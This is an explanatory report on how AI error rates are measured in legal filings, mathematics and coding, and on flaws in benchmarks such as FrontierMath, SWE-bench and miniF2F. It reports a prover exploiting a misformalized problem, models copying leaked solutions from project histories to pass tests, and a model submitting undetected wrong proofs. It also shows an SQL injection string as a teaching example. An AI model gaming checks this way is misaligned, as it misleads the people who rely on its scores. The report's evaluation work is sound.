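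These cases show that a type of error happens and that people fail to catch it, even when their reputations depend on it. A single example can also refute an absolute claim, such as a company's promise that its tool never invents a case.

A count of bad filings doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Five hundred bad filings would be one in 2,000 if there were a million, and one in 20,000 if there were ten million. The count also includes only errors that got past the lawyer and were later noticed. It can rise while models improve, because more lawyers use them or because judges have learned to look for errors. If use grows fivefold while the error rate halves, the number of bad filings still rises to two and a half times what it was.

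To turn incidents into a rate, someone would have to take a random sample of filings, find out which ones lawyers had prepared with AI, and check every citation in them. Checking the citations would be the easier step because courts hold the filings. Finding out who used AI, and which product, would depend on lawyers' honest answers or on the companies' records.

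## Errors in mathematics and reasoning

Anyone with enough training can check a mathematical proof without an outside source, whereas checking a legal citation requires looking up the case. Whether the proof is correct also doesn't depend on the date or the country. This should make mathematics the easiest subject in which to test a reliability claim, but reading proofs is slow, so testers usually compare only the final answer with a key. They can also have experts grade the written proof, or require a formal proof, in which a computer program can check every step.

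### What each method of checking misses

Comparing final answers is practical for thousands of problems, but it doesn't check how the model reached them. Suppose a test asks for the largest number of regions a circle can be divided into by joining five points on it with straight lines. One, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions, so a model that keeps doubling will correctly answer 16. For six points, doubling gives 32, but the correct number is 31. A model using this false rule would get full marks on a test that asked only about five points. Test writers can choose problems whose answers are harder to guess, but a model can still reach a correct answer through an argument with a gap in it.

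Experts who read the whole argument can catch a false rule, but they need time and don't always agree. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished research problems, uses two or three referees per problem. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the referees choose among four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected. For the middle grades, they also record whether the fault is in the mathematics or the citations.

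If each referee misses a fatal error 30% of the time, independently of the others, the error gets past two referees 9% of the time and past three 2.7% of the time. Real referees don't miss errors independently, because a persuasive mistake tends to fool all of them, and language models write persuasively even when they are wrong. Models also produce proofs much faster than people can read them, and tired referees probably miss more errors.

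A computer can check proofs without tiring. In Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, an author writes out the definitions, the theorem and the argument, and a small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from earlier ones. If the program accepts the proof and the author has added no extra assumptions, the theorem is true as stated. People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means.

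Stating a problem in Lean can go wrong in small ways. When Lean divides one whole number by another, it drops the remainder, so 1/4 equals 0 unless whoever writes the problem marks the numbers as fractions. Suppose a problem assumes that x^(1/4) = 2 and asks for a proof that x = 16. If Lean treats 1/4 as 0, the assumption becomes x⁰ = 2, or 1 = 2. Anything follows from a false assumption, so Lean would accept a proof that x is 16 and also a proof that x is 17.

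In a discussion thread, the Lean community (2025) described an error in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems written in formal language. One problem had been formalized incorrectly, and DeepSeek's Prover V2 apparently "proved" it by exploiting the mistake. The teams behind that model and a rival had both overlooked the error. One mathematician in the thread suspected that the model had learned to spot such errors in training. A tester can look for these errors by trying to derive a contradiction from a problem's assumptions before giving the problem to a model.

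Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new, or who deserves credit for it.

### From failed olympiad proofs to formal ones

In March 2025, Petrov and colleagues had experts grade models' written proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the marks and every other model less than 5%. Some of these models were already doing well in contests that graded only final answers, so high scores in those contests were weak evidence that the models could construct a proof.

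Four months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. Customers could use a weaker version of Google's model, which Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* rated at bronze-medal level on the same problems. This version also got a grade-school word problem wrong and several times cited papers that did not exist or did not contain the stated result. Companies often marked their own models' proofs. xAI did this for Grok 4 on the USA olympiad, without much transparency, as Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* points out.

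By autumn 2026, AI systems were producing computer-checked proofs of major results. In September, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem that asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. The model took 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* adds that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem and that OpenAI published an ordinary written proof and one that Lean had checked.

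The proof shows that a fluid that starts out smooth can break down under a smooth external force. This settles the official problem, which allows such a force, but doesn't show whether a fluid can break down without one. A reader who sees only the headline won't notice the difference between these two questions.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *TheoPhysEval* that AI agents also solved the "dying percolation conjecture" in 2026, and that its proof exists in Lean too. In an endless grid where each link is open at random, an infinite connected cluster appears once the share of open links passes a threshold. The conjecture is that no such cluster exists at exactly that threshold.

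These proofs don't show that the agents' error rate is low. Agents can make any number of faulty attempts, but Lean rejects those and the public sees only the proofs it accepts. Someone who asks a chatbot for a proof usually has no such filter.

### FrontierMath

OpenAI's claim of 98% for GPT-6 Astra comes from FrontierMath, which grades final answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes 338 original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1–3 have 295 problems, from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 has 43 at research level. Twelve problems are public, and Epoch AI keeps the rest private. A model can write up to a million tokens and run Python code, and it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. The prompt also asks the model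 to explain its reasoning, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know the details of this arrangement. Under its contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role, and it did not have that permission when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

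Epoch AI has tested whether OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems and solutions helps its models. Before the benchmark's 2026 revision, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. These results are mildly reassuring, but OpenAI lacked the solutions to only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, so the comparison would usually miss an advantage of less than about 20 percentage points.

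Errors in the benchmark itself turned out to be a much bigger problem. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one in 20, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In version 2, released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350.

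If a third of the old problems were unusable, a perfect model would have scored only about 67% on version 1. GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, would then have solved about three quarters of the sound problems. In an October 2025 newsletter listed on its page *AI in math*, Epoch AI estimated that models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. Faulty problems may account for much of the rest.

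The table gives scores on Tier 4. The figure for GPT-5 Pro comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

| Model | Score | Version of the test | Who ran or published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 1 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 1 | Epoch AI |
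| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | 2 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 2 | OpenAI's Astra announcement |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 2 | OpenAI's Astra announcement |

Part of the jump between versions comes from the corrections, but the rise within version 2 can't. People did far worse than today's models on the earlier version. In a competition on a subset of the problems, human teams averaged 19%, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*

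OpenAI doesn't make clear who ran the test behind Astra's score. The score covers all 41 private problems in Tier 4, but OpenAI previously had only 28 of them, so either Epoch AI ran at least part of the test or OpenAI has since received more problems. If Epoch AI still withholds the other 13, Astra solved nearly all of those without OpenAI having seen the solutions, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the score.

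Astra solved four more problems than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 87.8%. Even if Fable solved nothing that Astra missed, the two models differ on only four problems, and two equally good models would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. FrontierMath can therefore no longer separate the best models with any confidence. On 22 September, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*).

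A correct answer also doesn't show that the model did the work the problem's author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that had defeated all earlier models, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of that work. Such a find would be useful in research, but it is stronger evidence that the model can search well than that it has the skill the problem was meant to test.

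### When the answer key is wrong

For TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical one without AI in about a day or less. The researchers added numerical values to the questions so that a program could mark the answers. Five agents each tried every problem once with web search and once without.

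| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's 49 correct answers cost about $2.30 per problem. The researchers first thought it had got several more problems wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they learned that the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors and that Astra had been right each time. No agent solved the one remaining problem, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve and depends partly on a loose reading of the question.

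Once a model makes fewer mistakes than the people who write the answer key, its measured error rate mostly reflects mistakes in the key. Rechecking only the problems where the model and the key disagree doesn't fully fix this, because both may contain the same mistake. This is a real possibility here, since some of the experts had used AI to help solve their own problems.

The sample is also small, so even with 49 successes in 50, Astra's true success rate on problems like these could be as low as about 89%. Because a program checked only the final numbers, the result doesn't show how often the derivations were sound.

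### Checking claims of new mathematics

When a company announces a mathematical discovery, there is no known answer to check it against, so someone has to establish whether the proof is right, whether it is new, and how much of it the model did. In October 2025 OpenAI presented existing solutions as new. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. Two mathematicians, one of them on leave at OpenAI, had used ChatGPT to search for forgotten solutions. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, one of them wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

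Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, he explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted his post. Even a formal proof would not have exposed the mistake, because the mathematics was correct and other people had already published it.

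Literature search is still useful. Scientific American reports that AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved in the following months, mostly by finding old papers. In many cases, though, models combined known theorems into new or better solutions.

OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when one of its models disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* describes how mathematicians found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewrote it as a shorter proof. Bloom read the model's full output and wrote about it in an article that OpenAI published alongside the result. His review is a good check on one proof, but OpenAI chose which result to show him, so the review doesn't show how many of the model's other attempts failed.

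A list of problems fixed in advance would provide that denominator. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a list of 68 open problems, selected by Bloom and stated in Lean. Models must prove or disprove each within a fixed budget. The formal statements still depend on human judgement, since Erdős sometimes posed problems ambiguously and, as Quanta Magazine (2026) notes, Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

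A group of mathematicians set up First Proof because they were frustrated with companies that claimed new proofs without showing how they got them, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*. For the first round, in February 2026, they published ten problems from their own research and gave everyone a week to solve them. Howlett (2026) covered the outcome in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, and later reported that several submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked, according to the introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. The rules forbade this help, but the organisers could not see what participants did on their own computers.

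In later rounds, First Proof (2026) ran the systems itself. In October it gave five systems ten new problems, with 24 hours each and no human input. Thirty reviewers then met for two days to grade the answers without knowing which system had written them. If each of the 50 possible answers had two or three referees, as in the previous round, each reviewer judged three to five proofs, which is more expert attention than most company announcements get.

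GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that runs on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Every answer from a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 contained major errors. With only ten problems, the difference between seven and nine could easily be chance. The count can also depend on how a correct answer is defined. First Proof credits ProofCouncil with two more correct answers than in the previous round, which implies a previous score of seven, but Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best score in that round was six.

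The October round also deducted marks for wrong answers, to give systems a reason to submit nothing when unsure. Astra apparently submitted ten solutions anyway, which would mean that three of its proofs were wrong and it had not detected the errors. Only four of the ten had adequate citations. First Proof published the problems, the AI and human solutions, and the referees' reports, so anyone who disagrees with a verdict can examine it.

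OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof needs a different kind of review because Lean has already checked the steps. People still need to judge whether the formal statement matches the official problem and whether the paper credits the earlier work it rests on. When OpenAI released the paper, Jacobs reported in *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* that mathematicians outside the company would review it.

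### Old problems with new numbers or wording

A model that has seen a problem before may repeat the old solution when the question changes. Huang and colleagues tested this in *MATH-Perturb* (2025) by altering 279 hard competition problems in two ways. The original method still worked in the first set, but a small change in wording made it fail in the second. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the second set than on the original problems. Some of the drop may be because the new problems were harder, but the researchers also saw models apply a familiar method without checking whether it still worked.

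The TheoPhysEval problems provide newer evidence, because the experts made many of them by changing parameters in calculations from their own papers. One problem moves a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 used formulas from the paper that hold only in five dimensions. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took the starting data from a relevant paper instead of the question. It made this mistake only when it had web search, so access to the source can mislead a model. Astra solved both problems.

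Most of the agents did almost as well without web search, although many of the problems require detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of that literature. For the best models, this knowledge now seems to help much more than it misleads, at least on these problems.

The researchers didn't test the models on the published originals, so nobody can calculate how much the changes lowered each model's score. A tester who wants that number could give the model both versions of each problem and apply the same paired test used to compare an app with its programming interface. The altered problems should be no harder than the originals for someone who has seen neither, and the best way to confirm this is to have people try both.

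### How often ordinary answers are wrong

Most people ask models for help with homework, a loan or a spreadsheet, but there is much less evidence about how well models answer such questions than about how well they solve research problems. *Humanity's First Exam* showed that leading models still fail on some easy questions, but it used questions chosen because models had found them difficult.

*Physics* (2025) is a benchmark of university-level problems that are closer to a student's coursework, and its results include models from 2026. GPT-6 Astra answered 90.4% of 602 problems correctly, so 58 answers counted as wrong. GPT-6 Sol scored 90.0%, the older GPT-5.6 Sol 89.9%, and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, 88.5%.

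An error rate of almost 10% on coursework is hard to reconcile with 2% on research problems that take an expert a day. Mistakes in the benchmark's answer key are a likely cause, because the scores of very different models stop at about the same level, and because both FrontierMath and TheoPhysEval had more mistakes in their solutions than their experts first thought. If 5% of the key's answers were wrong, about 30 of the 58 errors counted against Astra would be mistakes in the key, and Astra's true error rate would be about 5%. Physicists could test this explanation by re-examining the problems on which all the best models were marked wrong.

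The error rate is probably higher for longer arguments. The clearest figure for a current model working without a checker comes from First Proof, where three of ten proofs were wrong. With so small a sample, the true error rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%, and the problems came from research.

More AI-assisted mathematics now reaches the public before peer review. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These numbers don't show how many of the papers contain mistakes, or whether mistakes are more common in them than in papers written without AI.

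A proper estimate of the error rate in everyday use would start with a random sample of real questions. If the true rate is about 2%, measuring it to within half a percentage point takes roughly 3,000 independent answers. Checking them at ten minutes each would take a competent person 500 hours. Companies have the questions and could pay for the work, but an outsider would first have to obtain the questions without exposing the people who asked them.

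## Errors in computer code

Programmers check code mainly by running tests, which are small programs that call the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Most coding benchmarks check a model's code the same way and count a task as solved if every test passes. This is fast and cheap, and nobody has to read the code. But tests cover only the inputs someone thought of, whereas a Lean proof covers every case of the theorem it states.

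### How code can pass its tests and still be bad

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that finds a user in a database by name, and the model writes this in Python:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The tests look up Alice, who is in the database, and Zoe, who isn't. The function returns Alice's record for the first and an empty list for the second, so both tests pass. But the function fails for a user called O'Brien, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and reports an error. It is also vulnerable to an attack called SQL injection. If a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` into the search box, the database looks for users whose name is x or for whom 1 equals 1. The second condition is true for every user, so the database returns the whole table.

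A version without these faults might still be unfit to merge into the project's main code. For example, the project may already have a function for database queries that also logs who looked up what. The maintainers, who decide what goes into the project, would want new code to use that function.

Adding tests helps less than one might expect. If a bug affects one input in 1,000, a hundred randomly chosen tests will all miss it about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). Testing is even less reassuring for security flaws, because attackers look for the inputs that the tests missed.

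Tests can also fail correct code. If a test calls `find_user` and the model named its function `get_user`, the test fails, even if nobody told the model which name to use.

### SWE-bench Verified

The best-known coding benchmark had this last problem on a large scale. SWE-bench came out in 2023 and takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how a task works:

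1. The benchmark's makers pick a bug report that the project's developers have resolved, along with the pull request (a proposed change to the code) that resolved it.
2. They restore the code to its state before the fix.
3. They collect two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes after the fix. The other passes both before and after, and shows whether a change has broken something that used to work.
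4. The model gets the bug report and the old code, but not the tests.
5. The harness applies the model's change and runs both sets. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Many of the original tasks were vague or had unfair tests. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and released the best 500 in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). AI companies then quoted the benchmark in most of their announcements. By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

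OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that were missing from the description. One task was to produce diagrams that show Python's type hints. The developers' own fix included a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, so a working solution without a function of that name fails. In 18.8% of the 138, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

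The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 tasks that weren't audited may include more. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 96 tasks, so faulty tests could account for most of its apparent errors. An audit of failures would also miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those.

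Leaked solutions, by contrast, raised scores. The projects and their fixes are public, so models may have seen them in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification code. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the software being fixed, had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

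OpenAI did not say how many tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can work out how far the leaks and the faulty tests offset each other. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other companies to do the same. OpenAI had little to lose by this, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But OpenAI's evidence counted against its own models too, and Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

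OpenAI's recommendation of the replacement, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, lasted less than five months. Scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the tasks broken, while a review by human engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

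If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task but no broken ones would score 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some of those had tests so weak that incomplete fixes passed. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were cheating by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

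In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reports that it reproduced OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro. The scores were accurate, but rerunning the benchmark would not have revealed that it was faulty.

### Scores on newer benchmarks

Newer benchmarks try to avoid these faults by using tasks that experienced developers wrote for the benchmark, or code that was never public. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and set criteria for whether they would merge a solution. A solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total across all the criteria, so a model's average score isn't the share of tasks it solved.

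| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Older version (1.1) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The instructions are deliberately incomplete. A prompt may report a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, and the model should fix both. This is closer to how people talk to a coding agent, but it makes the result depend on what the maintainers think a good developer would infer. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, often because reviewers had found a subtle mistake in the project's version, in one case a security hole.

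Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, ran the tests itself. It compared eight models on both the old and new versions. SWE-2, apparently Cognition's own model, fell from third place on the old version to sixth on the new one, which suggests that Cognition didn't design the new version to favour it.

*Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), from the company Specific Labs, tests models on private code licensed from real businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, came first in September with 38.8%. Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and harness 640 times in total, or 80 times each, but on only ten tasks. The standard error of Fable's score is therefore somewhere between about 5 points, if the 80 runs were independent, and about 15, if the model always passed or always failed a given task.

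Epoch AI's index, which combines several software benchmarks, offers a more independent comparison. Lee reports scores of 167 for Fable 5.1 and 164 for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The index is a scale for ranking models, so these scores don't show how often either model's code is wrong.

### Code that maintainers would accept

METR has twice compared automated tests with human review. Its *Research Update* (2025) describes a small study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts, including four that had passed the tests, and found none fit to merge without further work. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and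 one got the main function wrong in a way the tests missed. METR estimated that fixing each of these four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a developer needed for a whole task.

Zero out of four is weak evidence, since the true share of mergeable code among attempts that pass could be as high as 53%. In a much larger follow-up, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks. Five models from 2024 and 2025 wrote these pull requests, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without being told which changes were written by humans and which by AI.

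The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had previously accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the share of tasks with acceptable code was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. METR's unadjusted figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI changes that passed the tests, a little over half the human rate.

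The adjustment is uncertain. The 68% is based on 47 changes, so it has a standard error of about seven points, which METR left out of its margins of error. Adjusting a rate of 34% gives 50%, but the adjusted rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 62%. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because they had one try while human developers usually revise their work after comments, and because the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes. METR stresses that better prompts might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may be quite different for late-2026 models.

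### Whether AI saves developers time

Correcting code after it passes the tests uses up some of the time saved in writing it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 to measure the total effect on working time. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks with AI took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

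That result is now out of date as a measure of AI tools, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust testimonials. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers even these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, so the true saving was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers from joining.

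Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents raised programmers' productivity, but some of the time saved was lost because reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. The code may have been worse, or the changes may have been bigger or harder to follow.

### Defects and security flaws

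Human code has bugs too, so a defect rate for AI code means little without a human rate to compare it with. Many studies don't include one. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) lists 12 related studies, and only four of them compare AI code directly with human code.

A widely repeated figure is that 45% of AI-written code samples failed security tests. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites it from a secondary source, but it matches a figure published in 2025 by Veracode, which sells software for finding security flaws, so it should be treated as a vendor's figure unless someone shows otherwise. The same paper cites academic work by Schreiber and Tippe, who found detectable weaknesses in about 12% of 7,703 AI-written files from public projects. Neither figure comes with a comparable rate for human-written code.

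Improta and colleagues compared code written by AI with code written by people. They took 787,562 functions from public projects in the programming languages Python, Java and C, and had AI models write each function again from its description. They then used scanning programs to look for known patterns of bad code. In Python and Java, the AI versions had more security warnings, and more severe ones, than the human versions. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand and easily make dangerous mistakes, the human versions had more of the severe warnings.

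The main comparison used older models, such as Qwen2.5-Coder. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and scanners gave defect warnings on about two thirds of them and security warnings on about a third. But the researchers had picked those tasks because they tended to produce problems, so the rates don't represent ordinary work. Scanners also raise false alarms, and a model given only a function's description has no information about the checks made elsewhere in the project.

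Pull requests in real projects avoid this last problem. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 by people, all from December 2024 to July 2025. A pattern search found possible security flaws in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the human ones. People were more likely to leave passwords in the code. The rate varied by agent and was 1.6% for Cursor but 9.5% for Claude Code, whose changes were also much larger.

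In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) used the same collection of pull requests but counted later repairs. Human annotators and a language model judged whether a later change fixed a mistake in an earlier one. In the period when the two groups can be compared, 3.68% of agents' merged changes needed such a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

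| What the study counted | AI code | Human code |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that passed tests and that maintainers would merge (METR) | about 37% | 68% |
| Merged changes that needed a fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Changes with a possible security flaw (Kraishan) | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Merged changes with a reversal within 90 days (Kraishan) | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
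| Samples that failed security tests (probably Veracode) | 45% | no figure |

Kraishan found that projects reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human ones, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that Codex's changes needed fixes more often than any other agent's. These findings can both be true, because projects can fix small bugs and reverse only the changes that were a bad idea. Kraishan's count is also rough. It is based on messages about reversals on the file that a pull request changed most, so it may include reversals of other people's changes to that file.

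Fix rates can mislead because they depend partly on how easy bugs are to fix. In about 70% of the fixes to agents' changes, the agent that wrote the change also wrote the fix. If an agent makes minor bugs almost effortless to fix, people will fix more of them, and the agent's record will look worse.

These rates leave out code that reviewers rejected. In Kraishan's data, projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, 76% of people's and 43% of GitHub Copilot's. Strict reviewers can make a weak agent's merged code look good. People also choose which tasks to give an agent, and may keep the hardest for themselves. This evidence suggests that in 2025, agents' merged code in popular open-source projects was roughly as sound as human code, with somewhat more small bugs.

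### The large rewrites of 2026

In 2026 engineers used agents on far larger jobs than any benchmark contains. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude rewrote about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support. He or she put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

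Nobody could have checked the Bun rewrite by reading it in that time. At 500 lines an hour, reading 535,000 lines takes more than 1,000 hours, and 11 days is only 264 hours. The engineer had to rely mostly on automatic checks, and a rewrite is unusually well suited to them because the old program defines what the new one should do. Bun's existing tests are mostly written in TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript, and run against the finished program, so they work whether that program is written in Zig or Rust. Engineers can also give both versions the same input and compare the results. Rust's compiler provides another check by rejecting many of the memory mistakes that make C dangerous.

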